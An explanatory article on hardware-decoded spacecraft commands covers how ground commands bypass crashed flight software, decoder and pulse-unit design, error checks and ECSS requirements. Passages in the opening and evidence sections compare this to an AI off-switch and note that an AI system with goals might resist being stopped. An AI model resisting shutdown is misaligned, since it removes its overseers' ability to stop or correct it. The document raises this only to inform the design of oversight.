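# Hardware-decoded spacecraft commands for recovery when flight software fails

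## How commands reach a spacecraft and why software can block them

A hardware-decoded command is a radio instruction that dedicated circuits on a spacecraft recognise and carry out without flight software, the programs running on the spacecraft's main computer. Most telecommands, the instructions that the ground sends by radio, depend on that software. A crashed computer can therefore leave a spacecraft unresponsive to nearly everything its operators send, even though its radio works and its batteries are full. Hardware-decoded commands exist to recover from this situation, typically by resetting the processor or switching power to a spare computer. Operators then return to ordinary telecommands for the rest of the repair.

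The arrangement is decades old, but it also bears on the newer question of how to build an AI off-switch, meaning any way for people to stop an AI system whether or not it cooperates. An off-switch also has to work without the software it acts on. The comparison is limited because an AI system, unlike crashed flight software, may have goals that lead it to act on the fact that people can stop it.

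### The ordinary route

On a typical larger spacecraft, an ordinary telecommand passes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens there | Must flight software be working? |
|---|---|---|
| Ground station | A transmitter sends the command as a pattern on a radio signal | No |
| Spacecraft antenna and receiver | The receiver turns the signal back into a stream of bits | No |
| Command decoder | A circuit checks the bits for errors and passes on valid command data | No |
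| Main computer | Software unpacks the command and works out what it means and where it should go | Yes |
| Data bus | The computer sends a message along shared wiring to the right unit | Yes |
| Device | A heater comes on, a valve opens, an instrument changes mode | No, but the device waits for the bus message |

The fourth and fifth rows show where software can block a command. A command reaches the main computer inside a transfer frame, a standard envelope for the radio link that has to be opened. On New Horizons, NASA's probe to Pluto, software on the main processor opens the frame (Fountain, Kusnierkiewicz and colleagues, *The New Horizons Spacecraft*, 2007). Some commands then take effect inside the computer, for instance by changing a software setting. Others have to travel on to another unit, so the computer must also run the bus.

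The bus depends heavily on the computer. ESA's *Onboard Computers and Data Handling* describes MIL-STD-1553, the usual bus in European spacecraft, as present in virtually all of the agency's systems. It connects one bus controller to as many as 31 remote terminals. The controller is generally the main computer, and according to the lecture notes in TU Delft's *Command & Data Handling*, it leads every exchange. A terminal transmits only after the controller has addressed it. Many spacecraft also carry a separate box that operates switches and reads sensors for the computer, but the computer controls that box too, so the box adds no independence from the computer.

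Small satellites can be more vulnerable to software failure. The Delft notes describe the dedicated command decoder as equipment for larger spacecraft. If a small satellite's main computer also decodes commands, those commands depend on software one stage earlier.

### How working hardware becomes unreachable

Suppose the main processor hangs, perhaps because a charged particle has flipped a bit in its memory and the program has hit an invalid instruction. The receiver still picks up commands and the decoder still finds them valid, but they go into a buffer that no running program empties. Traffic on the bus has stopped, so the terminals receive nothing. An operator cannot switch on a working spare radio, even though the command to do so has reached the spacecraft.

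A reset loop has much the same effect. The computer restarts, encounters the same fault during or soon after start-up, and restarts again, as happened to NASA's Mars rover Spirit in 2004. If the computer restarts before the command-handling program can run, no command gets through. If the program does run for a while, controllers have perhaps seconds or minutes to reach it, and the next restart may erase their command from working memory.

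When memory is full, software may reject a command or abort, because it needs free memory to queue a command, open a file or start a task. Restarting clears the working memory but not a full file store, so software that has to read that store at start-up can fail at every restart.

A faulty software upload can also block commands. TU Delft notes that ordinary telecommands can replace all of the onboard software, so operators can send up a new version whose command handling does not work. The correction would then have to go through the same broken command handling.

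These cases may look alike from the ground, because flight software normally also prepares the telemetry, the status data that a spacecraft sends down. Many designs therefore include high-priority telemetry, a small set of basic status data that stays available when flight software is not running. *Space segment operability* (ECSS, 2025), a European space engineering standard, defines it as telemetry that gives the status of mission-critical equipment under all circumstances, normally without a microprocessor.

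### The bypass and its names

A few commands can still work when the computer is blocked, because they bypass it. ESA's *Architectures of Onboard Data Systems* describes two routes for a telecommand once the spacecraft has validated it. A normal command goes to the computer, which processes it or relays it on the bus. A high-priority command goes to a command pulse distribution unit (CPDU), a circuit that sends an electrical pulse down one chosen wire without involving any software. The pulse may drive a latching relay, a switch that a short pulse sets and that stays set without power, so the effect lasts after the pulse ends.

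Hardware-decoded commands cover only a limited set of critical functions. In the Delft account, they mostly switch a subsystem on or off or return it to its default settings. They also share the first part of the route that ordinary commands take, so an antenna, receiver or decoder that fails without a working spare stops both kinds of command.

Names for these commands differ between agencies and companies. ECSS calls telecommands that reach their destination without onboard software "essential telecommands" and reserves "high priority command" for the pulse commands that go through a CPDU. TU Delft uses "high priority commanding" for the alternative route as a whole. Southwest Research Institute, an American developer of spacecraft electronics, has used "Level-0" in *Spacecraft and instrument Level-0 command and data handling subsystem*, and the hardware listed in its *Advanced Uplink and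 Downlink Processing Solutions* includes a "safe mode command decoder". Component data sheets sometimes use "direct telecommand". Security analysts use "hardware commands", and Aerospace Corporation's *Malicious Use of hardware commands* also calls them "backdoor" commands.

"Critical" is the term most likely to mislead, because sources use it differently. Fountain and colleagues use "critical command decoder" for a circuit that executes commands without the processor. In ECSS usage, a critical telecommand activates a mission-critical function, one that can permanently degrade the mission if it runs wrongly or at the wrong moment. Such a command can go through the processor or bypass it. The Aerospace Corporation uses the term much as ECSS does, for commands that commonly manoeuvre the spacecraft or change its configuration or software. ECSS also defines a "device telecommand", which is similar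 to a hardware-decoded command but not equivalent, because onboard hardware executes it but it may well arrive over the ordinary bus.

### What surrounds the bypass on board

Spacecraft carry redundant units, which are spare copies of important devices, so they can switch to another computer if one fails. Designers often group these units into an A side and a B side.

Most hangs should not need a command from the ground. A watchdog timer resets the computer unless the software keeps restarting the timer, so software that has stopped running normally triggers a reset within a short time. If the fault survives the reset, the watchdog can keep resetting the computer in a loop. The watchdog is part of fault protection, the onboard software and hardware functions that detect failures and respond to them without the ground. Distance makes these functions necessary. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered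 by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* points out that the growing delay between a command and the returning telemetry limits how quickly people can respond to a failure on a mission to the outer planets.

Fault protection often ends in safe mode, a minimal state in which the spacecraft stays powered and reachable while it waits for instructions, but an anomaly can prevent the spacecraft from entering it. ESA's *Work ongoing to restore contact with Proba-3's Coronagraph* (2026) reported that in February 2026 an anomaly on the Coronagraph, one of the mission's two spacecraft, led to a progressive loss of orientation and prevented the expected entry into safe mode. The solar panel no longer faced the Sun. A ground station received telemetry again after more than a month of silence, and ESA's *Proba-3's Coronagraph is alive!* (2026) described the spacecraft as by then stable in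 safe mode.

When no telemetry comes down, operators can still try blind commanding, which means sending commands without data to show whether they arrived or worked. ESA did this with its Jupiter probe Juice in July 2025. The software function that switches the radio's signal amplifier relies on a timer that returns to zero every 16 months. The function was using the timer when it reset, so the amplifier stayed off. According to ESA's *Juice team resolves anomaly on approach to Venus* (2025), controllers could have waited 14 days for an automatic reset, but they chose to send commands blind over about 200 million km, waiting 22 minutes to see whether each one had worked. Six attempts to turn an antenna towards Earth failed. After almost 20 hours of work, a command to activate the amplifier brought the signal back. ESA did not specify whether software or a circuit decoded that command, and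 an ordinary telecommand could have worked because the spacecraft was otherwise in excellent condition, so the recovery is good evidence for blind commanding but only weak evidence for hardware decoding.

### Before there was a computer to bypass

On a spacecraft with no computer, every command is hardware-decoded. Pioneer 10, which NASA launched towards Jupiter in 1972, worked this way. Invention & Technology's *The Spacecraft That Will Not Die* explains that a full onboard computer would have been far too heavy and power-hungry, so people on Earth flew the probe by remote control.

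*Pioneer Odyssey* (Fimmel, Swindell and Burgess, 1974) describes Pioneer 10's command equipment. Two command decoders and a command distribution unit handled 222 different commands, 73 for the experiments and 149 for the spacecraft itself, including commands to switch to redundant components. Each message was 22 bits long and travelled at one bit per second, so sending one command took 22 seconds. If the decoder could not verify a message, the distribution unit did not act on it. A small memory held five commands for moments when the probe was behind Jupiter or when a sequence had to run faster than the radio link allowed. The Jupiter encounter took more than 16,000 commands and two years of planning. The probe also had some fault protection that did not need a computer, since it could swap its two receivers automatically after a period of inactivity (Planetary Data System, *Pioneer 10 Spacecraft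 Description*).

At first, computers were an extra source of commands in this arrangement. The US Navy's TIP navigation satellites, whose design began in 1969, had digital logic that executed relay commands and loaded the computer's memory. In the design described in *A Demonstration of the Value of Spacecraft Computers* (Jenkins, 1984), the flight computer issued a command by feeding its bits into the front end of the same command system at 10 bits per second. The ground could command the satellite without the computer. This mattered because whenever low battery voltage cut the main power, operators had to reload and restart the flight software, often in passes of only about eight minutes. A loader program hard-wired into 64 words of read-only memory made the restart possible.

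Later designs put the computer in the middle of the route, and the hardware-decoded commands remain from the older scheme. The older scheme was not safer in every way, though. When solar panels failed to unfold on two of the satellites, new software written after launch rescued part of each mission. Jenkins, who was arguing for onboard computers, thought hard-wired logic could never have done this.

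### What the evidence can show

Design documents are the best source on how a particular bypass works, including which commands it accepts. They describe what engineers intended and built, but not whether the circuit still works after ten years of radiation and cold. Tests before launch can only partly predict this.

A standard contains the requirements that agencies and manufacturers have agreed on. It is limited evidence about any one spacecraft, because ECSS expects each mission to tailor those requirements to its needs.

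Reports of in-flight failures come closest to a real test of hardware-decoded commands, but they are few and biased towards successful recoveries. Engineers can read the logs of a recovered spacecraft, but can only guess whether a lost one received the last command. Reliability analysis tries to compensate for the small number of cases by calculating a system's probability of failure from the failure rates of its parts. The result depends on the accuracy of those rates and on the assumption that redundant units fail independently. A common-cause failure, in which one event disables several redundant units, can make a low estimated probability of failure nearly worthless.

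Security analysis considers deliberate attacks rather than accidents. The Aerospace Corporation warns that hardware commands bypass many of the traditional protections and can be dangerous if left unprotected. This kind of analysis can identify how an attacker could get in, but it can't estimate how often that will happen.

The theory of AI shutdown uses mathematical models, not spacecraft, to work out when an agent with goals would let people switch it off and when it would resist. A proof in this theory holds for every system that fits its assumptions. Spacecraft records cannot show whether a real AI system fits those assumptions, because the flight software had no preference about resets.

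## From radio signal to relay: how the hardware path is built

A hardware-decoded command goes through much the same checks as an ordinary telecommand, but circuits perform all of them and also generate the pulse that moves a switch. Dynex's *MA28140 Packet Telecommand Decoder* (2001), the datasheet of a European chip, describes these circuits step by step. The chip combines a command decoder with the core of a CPDU, or pulse unit. Its message formats are based on those of the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on common formats for their links. Spacecraft that use other formats need circuits that do similar work.

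### Finding the message

The receiver must first find where each bit begins and ends, a step called bit synchronisation. To make this easier, the ground station first sends an acquisition sequence, a run of bits that carries no command. In Dynex's example, the sequence is 16 octets (128 bits) long. Receivers take their timing from changes between 0 and 1, so a long run of identical bits later in the message could make them lose synchronisation. To prevent this, the ground station can scramble the message in a known pattern that the spacecraft reverses. The European standard requires this scrambling, while CCSDS leaves it optional, according to *Advanced channel coding for space mission telecommand links* (Baldi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2013).

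The decoder then searches for the start sequence, a fixed 16-bit pattern (EB90 in hexadecimal), and tolerates one wrong bit anywhere in it. It also accepts the pattern with every bit inverted, because a receiver can swap ones and zeros, and in that case it inverts the rest of the message as well. The tolerance helps when the signal is weak, but 34 of the 65,536 possible 16-bit patterns count as a start. In pure noise the decoder would find a false start about every 1,900 bits, so later checks are needed to reject them.

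Up to six receiver outputs can feed the MA28140. In its standard mode, the chip searches all of them at once and locks on to the first one that delivers a start sequence. If that receiver fails and its clock signal stops, the chip releases it after about a second and searches again, so a receiver that fails this way can't block a working one. A priority mode gives two of the inputs absolute precedence, for missions that need unconditional access to the decoder. Dynex warns that this mode departs from the European standard and recommends a thorough failure-mode analysis before use.

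### Repairing and rejecting bits

The command itself arrives in codeblocks of eight octets. Seven octets carry data, and the eighth holds seven parity bits and a filler bit. To obtain the parity bits, the ground treats the 56 data bits as the coefficients of a polynomial, shifts them up seven places and divides by

g(x) = x⁷ + x⁶ + x² + 1

in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The remainder, with its bits inverted, goes into the parity field. The circuit on board reverses the inversion and repeats the division.

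This can repair an error because the divisor g(x) factors into (x + 1)(x⁶ + x + 1). The factor x + 1 gives every valid block an even number of ones. One flipped bit makes the number odd, and two make it even again, so the circuit can distinguish a single error from a double one. The other factor produces a different remainder for an error in each of the 63 bit positions, so the circuit can identify which bit to flip back. The circuit corrects single errors and rejects blocks with double errors.

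Codeblocks are good at repairing light damage but poor at filtering out heavy damage. Three errors in a codeblock look like a single error, so the circuit changes a fourth bit and passes on bad data. Under its decoding rules, the chip would accept about one in four blocks of random bits.

A tail sequence of eight octets, designed to be unrepairable, ends the message. The decoder stops at the first block it cannot repair. It has no circuit to recognize the tail's particular pattern, so a badly damaged codeblock in the middle of a command also ends the message. The decoder passes on the blocks it had already accepted, and the next stage discards the fragment because its length is wrong.

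Baldi and colleagues called this code obsolete, although in 2013 it was still the only error-correcting code in the CCSDS and European telecommand standards. It needs a strong signal because the receiver decides whether each bit is a 0 or a 1 before correcting any errors. In their simulations, a decoder that also used the reliability of each received bit needed more than 2 decibels less signal, or roughly a third less power, and newer codes did better still. Working with a weaker signal matters for recovery because a spacecraft in trouble may have its antenna pointing the wrong way. But some of the stronger decoders always find a nearest valid block, so they can't detect the uncorrectable block that marks the end of a message, and designers would need a new way to mark it.

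### Opening the frame without software

The data from the codeblocks form a transfer frame, which circuits in the MA28140 unpack. The frame has a five-octet header, a data field and a two-octet cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which is also the remainder of a polynomial division. CCSDS treats the CRC as optional, but ECSS (2023) made it mandatory for European missions in its notice adopting the CCSDS frame format.

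The chip erases a frame if the check fails or if the frame's length differs from the one given in its header. It then compares the header of each remaining frame with values in a read-only memory, including the spacecraft's ID number and the number of a virtual channel, which is a logical address within the spacecraft.

Designers can let operators choose between two redundant decoders by virtual channel. Both decoders can carry the same memory contents, because one pin on each chip determines whether the last bit of its channel number is inverted. An operator who suspects that decoder A is faulty can address the frame to decoder B without any onboard system having to diagnose decoder A first.

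### Skipping the sequence count

Frames normally carry a sequence number from 0 to 255, and the chip accepts a frame only if it has the next expected number. This keeps ordinary commands in order, but it can hinder recovery. If a frame's number is too far from the expected one, the chip enters a lockout state and discards all numbered frames until the ground sends an unlock command. The chip also keeps accepted data in a single buffer until the recipient, often the main computer, collects them. If the computer hangs before collecting a command, the buffer stays full and the chip discards every numbered frame that follows, including any meant for the pulse unit.

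A bypass flag in the frame header solves both problems. When the ground sets it, the chip skips the sequence-count check, even in lockout, and overwrites whatever is in the buffer. Dynex describes this "expedited service" as a means of recovery when there is no telemetry or when something unexpected has happened. Without telemetry, operators cannot see which sequence number the chip will accept next.

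A bypass frame still has to pass all the other checks, but the chip will not detect if one is lost or arrives twice. It counts valid bypass frames in a two-bit counter that operators can read if telemetry is available.

### The address that leads to the pulse unit

The first octet of the frame's data field contains a six-bit multiplexer access point (MAP) identifier, which determines where the decoder sends the data. The MA28140 chip sends data with identifiers 1 to 62 to the computer and other external units. It sends data with identifier 0 to its internal pulse unit, and nothing to the computer's data lines. ECSS's *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (2016) describes 0 as the usual identifier for a pulse unit connected directly to its decoder, without cross-coupling. In that arrangement, decoder A serves only pulse unit A, so ground controllers have to switch decoders to reach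 pulse unit B.

Two flag bits in the same octet show whether the command is complete or is one segment of a longer command. The pulse unit rejects segments, which avoids the circuitry needed to store the first part, wait for the rest, put the parts in order and time out if one never arrived. Bypass frames would also provide no frame sequence number for detecting a missing part. This restriction matters little, because one unsegmented command can hold up to 120 pulse instructions, and a processor reset may need only one.

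The pulse unit copies the remaining packet into its own buffer. It runs a second CRC over the packet, checks that the length is an even number of octets between 10 and 248, and compares the header with the read-only memory. If any check fails, it erases the whole packet, so it never carries out just part of a damaged command list. A 16-bit status word for telemetry shows whether the latest packet passed and gives the sequence count of the last legal one.

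### From instruction to relay

Each pulse instruction takes up two octets. The first selects one of 256 outputs. Three bits of the second give an exponent X between 0 and 7, and the pulse lasts

2ˣ × D,

where D is 10.24 milliseconds with a 4 MHz clock. Pulses can thus range from about 10 milliseconds to 1.31 seconds. The 2016 ECSS standard keeps the same scheme and the same two octets but uses 12 bits for the output, enough for 4,096 lines, and allows a basic unit of 10 to 15 milliseconds.

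The MA28140 puts the output number on a bus and holds an "enable" signal on for the length of the pulse. External circuits send the pulse to the right wire and amplify it enough to move a relay. ECSS requires designers to declare the minimum and maximum pulse lengths for every connected output, because these limits depend on the equipment receiving the pulse. A relay may fail to move if the pulse is too short, and its coil may overheat if the pulse is too long.

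A typical latching relay has one coil for "on" and another for "off", each with its own wire. An operator commanding blind, without telemetry, can therefore safely send "computer B on" three times, because the extra pulses leave the relay on. A single wire that toggled the relay would be dangerous, because the operator wouldn't know whether the last pulse had switched the computer on or off. Some pulses go to reset inputs instead of relays. In the standard's example, the ground uses a pulse to reset a radio transponder or a sensor.

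The ground can't stop the pulse unit once it has accepted a packet. There is no abort command, and the unit ignores new packets while it is busy, including those in bypass frames. A packet with 120 pulses of maximum length would keep the unit busy for more than two and a half minutes.

### A worked example

The smallest possible command carries a single pulse instruction, for instance to reset the main processor. With the field lengths in the Dynex datasheet, the frame adds up as follows:

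| Part of the frame | Octets |
|---|---|
| Frame header | 5 |
| Segment header, with MAP identifier 0 | 1 |
| Packet header | 6 |
| One pulse instruction | 2 |
| Packet error check | 2 |
| Frame error check | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** |

Each codeblock carries seven octets of data, so the frame needs three codeblocks, with three octets of filler. The three codeblocks occupy 24 octets, the start sequence adds two, and the tail adds eight, for a total of 34 octets, or 272 bits.

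New Horizons has an emergency command rate of 7.8125 bits per second, according to Fountain and colleagues. At that rate the 272 bits would take about 35 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds at 2,000 bits per second. A 16-octet acquisition sequence increases these times to about 51 and 0.2 seconds. An authentication code, which the MA28140 can require, adds nine octets. These require a fourth codeblock, which takes about eight more seconds at the emergency rate. At Pluto, these delays would matter little because the signal takes 4.5 hours to arrive.

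The European command is 34 octets long, about 12 times the length of Pioneer 10's 22-bit messages. Only two of those octets specify the pulse unit's action, and the other 32 are used to find, address and check the command.

### How often a wrong command would get through

A 16-bit check has 65,536 possible values, and only one is correct for any given data. Random data therefore have a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. If a noisy link delivered one completely garbled frame every second, one would pass the check about every 18 hours.

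The chance of catching milder damage depends on which bits are flipped. According to ECSS, the check catches every error that flips an odd number of bits, every pair of flipped bits up to 65,535 bits apart, and every burst of up to 16 bits. It misses about 3 in 100,000 of the remaining errors, all of which flip an even number of bits.

It would be tempting to square the 1 in 65,536, since both the frame and the packet carry a check. For fully random data that is correct. For a real command damaged on the way up, it can be badly wrong, because both checks divide by the same polynomial,

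G(x) = x¹⁶ + x¹² + x⁵ + 1.

If all the flipped bits lie inside the packet, they can be written as a polynomial E(x). The packet check misses the error exactly when G(x) divides E(x). The frame check misses it exactly when G(x) divides the product of E(x) and a power of x. Since x and G(x) have no common factor, these two conditions are equivalent, and both checks miss the same errors.

The second check is still useful because the MA28140 calculates it from the data in the pulse unit's buffer. It can detect corruption that occurred after the frame check, such as from a fault while the chip was copying the packet.

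Noise is even less likely to imitate a whole command. The chip's rules determine 114 of the 144 bits in the 18-octet bypass frame, leaving only a 14-bit packet counter and the 16-bit instruction free. Random bits would form such a frame about once in 2¹¹⁴ (2 × 10³⁴) attempts. The realistic risks are that a genuine command is corrupted without being detected, or that someone sends a valid command they should not have sent. No error check can catch the second risk.

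### Four designs

The MA28140 dates from a time when a decoder took up a whole chip. It still needs an external read-only memory for the mission's settings, two kilobytes of working memory and a clock, as well as the pulse circuits. The core of the pulse unit was built into the decoder chip for reliability, because Dynex argues that a separate chip would make this critical function less dependable.

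The next generation began as a reusable design. ESA's *PDEC* describes a decoder core that Sandi Habinc of Gaisler Research wrote in 2003 in VHDL, a language for describing circuits. The core has three main parts: a telecommand decoder, a module that generates the pulses, and a selector that controls which source may use that module. Software tools can translate the VHDL into the layout of a dedicated chip or the settings for a programmable one. ESA lists a target speed of 20 MHz and results for two programmable chips, with the Xilinx version reaching 31 MHz and the Actel version only 17 MHz.

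Saab's space division built the same decoder into a larger chip that also prepares telemetry frames for transmission. Atmel's *Single Chip Telemetry and Telecommand AT7909E* (2007) describes this chip, which can work without a processor because it configures itself from a read-only memory after power-up.

The biggest change is that pulse instructions can also come from on board the spacecraft. Dynex describes the MA28140's pulse unit as accessible only from the ground. The AT7909E's pulse unit takes instructions from the telecommand decoder, the processor and a reconfiguration module. Atmel defines the reconfiguration module as an autonomous unit outside the chip, possibly a processor, that may send sequences of pulse instructions. If the main computer fails, such a module could switch off computer A and start computer B without waiting for the ground, using the same drivers and wires as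 ground commands.

This makes recovery faster, but the ground and the module can now issue conflicting commands. If operators switch off computer A because it is faulty, a module with a wrong diagnosis could switch it back on. The chip has an input that disables the module's access, and a link between the main and redundant pulse units keeps them from interrupting each other. The selector also becomes part of the emergency path, because a malfunctioning processor could delay a ground command by keeping the pulse unit busy.

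Southwest Research Institute's level-0 hardware puts more emphasis on telemetry. In *Spacecraft and instrument Level-0 command and data handling subsystem*, Epperly and Walls describe equipment that controls the spacecraft whenever the main processor is off-line. This can happen after a processor upset, during the first orbits after launch, or when the spacecraft sheds electrical loads to save power. The equipment collects a subset of normal telemetry from attitude control, power regulation, the solar arrays and the payload. It transmits this telemetry with a control word containing the command link's status, so operators do not have to send commands without feedback. The institute polled several spacecraft manufacturers to decide how many connections and measurements to include.

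On New Horizons, the critical command decoder is on the uplink card, the circuit board that also contains the command receiver. Each of the spacecraft's two electronics modules has one of these cards. The decoder, which Fountain and colleagues call a simple, robust mechanism, can reset the command and data handling processors, change which of them controls the bus, and carry out all other power switching commands.

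The decoder sends critical commands to the power distribution unit without using the processor or the main data bus. They travel over separate serial links, which come in redundant pairs. The power unit then does the switching, mostly with solid-state switches. This design needs much less wiring than a European pulse unit, which has a separate wire for every function, but digital logic in the power unit has to receive and interpret each message before it can switch anything.

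A decoder is useful only while its receiver has power. New Horizons normally keeps both command receivers on. They are among the loads whose primary and spare are both on by default, and switching off a spare requires both a software and a hardware enable. Running two receivers is a significant load for a spacecraft that runs on about 200 watts. A new digital design cut each receiver's power use from about 12 watts to 4, and Fountain and colleagues describe the total saving of 16 watts as mission-enabling.

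The spacecraft handles the most urgent case without help from the ground. The controlling processor produces a "heartbeat" once per second. If the heartbeat stops for 180 seconds, fault protection powers up the other processor and puts it in charge. A signal takes nine hours to make the round trip at Pluto, so the critical command decoder is meant for failures that this automatic switch does not resolve.

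### Is it really hardware?

The decoders in this section are digital. The MA28140, for example, stores data, counts frames and moves between defined states according to a table. Checking a 16-bit remainder and a spacecraft address with analogue parts would be impractical. According to TU Delft's lecture notes, the high-priority route typically uses only analogue components, which are less prone to radiation effects, and sends pulses or tones over simple electrical links. That is a fair description of the drivers, wires and relays in the last part of the path, but not of the decoders.

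Digital circuits are still well suited to these checks. According to ECSS, a CRC is particularly efficient in hardware and very complex in software. The circuit needs little more than a row of one-bit memories and a few gates to process each bit as it arrives.

It is harder to say whether programmable logic counts as hardware. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose internal connections engineers set after manufacture, normally from a description written in a language such as VHDL. Like a program, that description can contain mistakes. It might mishandle a rare sequence of events, such as a new frame arriving in the same clock cycle as the end of a pulse. Dedicated chips can have the same kinds of mistakes, since engineers usually design them from similar descriptions. The same decoder can even exist in both forms. ESA's *PTCD* is a VHDL model of the MA28140 decoder chip, and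 engineers can load it into an FPGA.

Programming permanently sets the connections in the Actel FPGA on ESA's list, while the Xilinx FPGA loads its connections from a memory every time it starts. A decoder in the Xilinx device therefore depends on that memory and on the loading process, and radiation can change the loaded connections in flight. If the spacecraft can rewrite the memory, operators can correct a design error after launch, but a bad update could disable the command path they need for recovery.

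For recovery, whether failed flight software can affect a circuit therefore matters more than whether the circuit is analogue or digital. Software has little opportunity to affect the MA28140, which takes its settings from pins and a read-only memory, and the computer only collects data from it. By contrast, a processor can configure the AT7909E through its control interfaces and can reach its internal bus, so a runaway program could in principle alter settings on which the decoder depends. The chip can limit how long a wrong value lasts by continuously refreshing its settings from the read-only memory, but whether a given spacecraft has this protection depends on how its designers set up the chip.

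A decoder in programmable logic keeps working when flight software crashes, but unlike simpler hardware circuits, it is too complex to check by eye. A spare copy doesn't protect against a design error, because if decoders A and B are built from the same source code, the sequence of events that jams one will also jam the other. Reusing a core on many missions gives engineers more chances to find such an error, but every spacecraft with that core carries the error until they find it.

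## What the standards require

A pulse unit can have hundreds of output wires. For European missions, *Space segment operability* sets the main rules on which functions should get one and what operators can count on when they send a pulse. ECSS, a joint effort of ESA, national space agencies and European industry associations, revised this standard in October 2025.

The standard uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "can" for description. Many of its examples are in notes that use "can", so they are not binding. Missions also select the requirements they need and add their own. The standard therefore shows what agencies and manufacturers intend, but a given European spacecraft may lack any of the features below.

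### Commands that must work without software

ECSS requires that the onboard command decoder can issue essential telecommands directly, without onboard software. A note lists five examples of functions that these commands can control. The uses in the right-hand column follow from what each device does:

| Function | Possible use in a recovery |
|---|---|
| Processor module on/off | Shut down a faulty computer and start the spare |
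| Processor module reset | Restart a computer that hangs |
| Watchdog enable/disable | Stop a timer from resetting a computer that needs longer to start |
| Reconfiguration module enable/disable | Stop automatic switching from undoing the ground's choice of computer |
| Transmitter on/off | Restore telemetry, or save power |

The watchdog and the reconfiguration module protect against computer failure, but they are on the list because they can interfere with a repair.

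The binding requirements are weaker than the list suggests. Essential telecommands bypass onboard software by definition, so a requirement that they work without it does not determine which functions need them. Which functions need them depends mostly on a broader requirement that telecommands be available for all equipment and functions in all normal and anticipated contingency conditions. ECSS notes that this implies essential telecommands for restoring command processing after a processor failure. If a mission's designers do not anticipate a contingency, the mission can meet the requirement without having a command for it.

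Even all five functions would not fix every software fault, because a reset achieves little if the computer then loads the same faulty program. ECSS requires enough memory for at least two complete copies of the software per processor module, and a single telecommand that selects which copy loads at the next reset. But it does not require this telecommand to bypass the software. If the software has to process the telecommand, a computer in a reset loop may never act on it, and recovery would then depend on the spare computer having a good copy.

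Essential telecommands also need redundant, independent hardware, which according to ECSS implies at least two decoders. Either decoder must be able to work with either receiver. At least two receivers, connected to different antennas, must be on at all times, and the spacecraft must accept commands in every mode and mission phase. The command for an action must be the same on every route, so operators do not have to prepare a second version for the spare route.

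These rules protect against a broken part better than against a design error, because two decoders built from the same source code can still count as independent hardware.

ECSS requires that the ground be able to command every onboard device individually, but commands over the ordinary data bus meet this requirement, so not every device needs a hardware route.

### Commands that are safe to send blind

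Three rules in the standard matter most when operators have no telemetry. A telecommand must keep the same meaning for the whole mission, which rules out commands that toggle between two states. Repeating a telecommand must not permanently damage or disable anything. No telecommand may permanently end the spacecraft's ability to receive and process commands.

The ban on toggles gives every telecommand the advantage of a latching relay with separate "on" and "off" wires, where extra copies change nothing. If the spacecraft starts on side A, a fixed command and a toggle have these effects:

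| Command | After one copy | After two copies |
|---|---|---|
| "Switch to B" | Side B | Side B |
| "Switch sides" | Side B | Side A |

Suppose an operator sends n copies, and each has an independent chance p of arriving. "Switch to B" works if at least one copy arrives, which has a probability of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

"Switch sides" leaves the spacecraft on side B only if an odd number of copies arrive. The probability of that is

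(1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2.

On a poor link where each copy of a command has a 20% chance of getting through, sending ten copies of "switch to B" works 89% of the time, while sending ten copies of the toggle "switch sides" works about 50% of the time. On a good link where each copy has a 90% chance, sending two copies instead of one raises the success rate of "switch to B" to 99% but lowers that of "switch sides" to 18%. These figures assume independent losses, but in practice losses are often not independent. If the antenna points the wrong way, every copy of either command may be lost.

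ECSS requires operators to command a mechanism to an absolute position, because a relative command such as "ten degrees further" would move it twice as far if it arrived twice. The spacecraft must also return a positive acknowledgement when it is already in the commanded state, so that operators don't mistake a harmless repeat for a failure.

The 2008 edition of the standard included a guide to what a mission loses by leaving out each rule. ECSS warned that without the rule on repetition, ground controllers would be unable to send commands safely when the situation on board was unclear, for instance because they lacked telemetry.

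The rule covers only permanent effects, so repeated commands can still do temporary harm. If a second "reset processor" command arrives while the computer is starting up, the computer has to start again. Operators who send resets blind need to leave enough time between them for startup to finish.

The rule against ending commandability still allows commands that cut off contact temporarily. For such cases, ECSS requires the spacecraft to start a contingency recovery, such as reconfiguring its radio equipment, if it receives no telecommand for a period that the ground has set. ECSS does not specify whether the timer for this period must run in hardware, and a timer in the flight software would not help if that software had crashed.

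The ban on any telecommand that permanently ends commanding appears to conflict with another requirement, that the ground be able to deactivate the spacecraft completely at the end of its life. According to a note, no onboard action can reverse this deactivation. ECSS does not explain how the two requirements fit together. A mission presumably has to treat deactivation as an agreed exception.

### Seeing whether a command worked

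High-priority telemetry, the counterpart to essential telecommands, provides basic status data without depending on flight software. ECSS requires it to show the status of the onboard computer equipment, the radio equipment and the critical latching current limiters. These limiters are electronic switches that cut power to a unit when it draws too much current, and then stay off. The data must be available for live transmission whenever at least one transmitter is on.

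The standards do not require the spacecraft to store high-priority telemetry, so the ground misses any sent while no station is receiving. If every transmitter is off, the ground receives no telemetry, and operators have to send commands without seeing their effects until they can switch a transmitter on.

The spacecraft must report whether it accepted each ordinary telecommand. ECSS exempts commands that hardware alone executes, such as those sent through a pulse unit. The likely reason, which ECSS does not state, is that a relay has no software to generate a report.

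The exemption covers only acceptance. The effect of every telecommand must still be observable in telemetry that is available whenever the command can work. A hardware-decoded command can work while the software is down, so the telemetry showing its effect cannot depend on that software. If the command changes a unit that produces or routes telemetry, ECSS expects the effect to appear in high-priority telemetry. "Transmitter off" is unusual because the best evidence that it worked may be the loss of signal.

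An acceptance report would show only that a command had arrived, and the relay could still have stuck. ECSS therefore requires status information to come from direct measurements, and calls this particularly essential for switches. At least two independently obtained measurements must show the state of every mission-critical function.

The missing report matters more when a command fails to move the switch, because the ground may not know whether the radio signal was too weak, the decoder rejected the message or the relay jammed. A status word from the decoder, like the one in the MA28140 chip, can narrow down the cause.

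### Overriding automatic protections

ECSS requires that the ground be able to switch any onboard fault-protection function on or off by telecommand, except for passive hardware such as fuses. In normal modes, a function that the ground has disabled must stay disabled until the ground enables it again, even if the spacecraft makes a routine change of mode.

The ground must also be able to disable automatic entry into safe mode, though ECSS describes this as a last resort for exceptional circumstances. Automatic entry is on by default, regular telemetry has to show whether it is on, and the spacecraft must be protected against accidental disabling of it. One suggested safeguard is to require an "unlock" command before the "disable" command.

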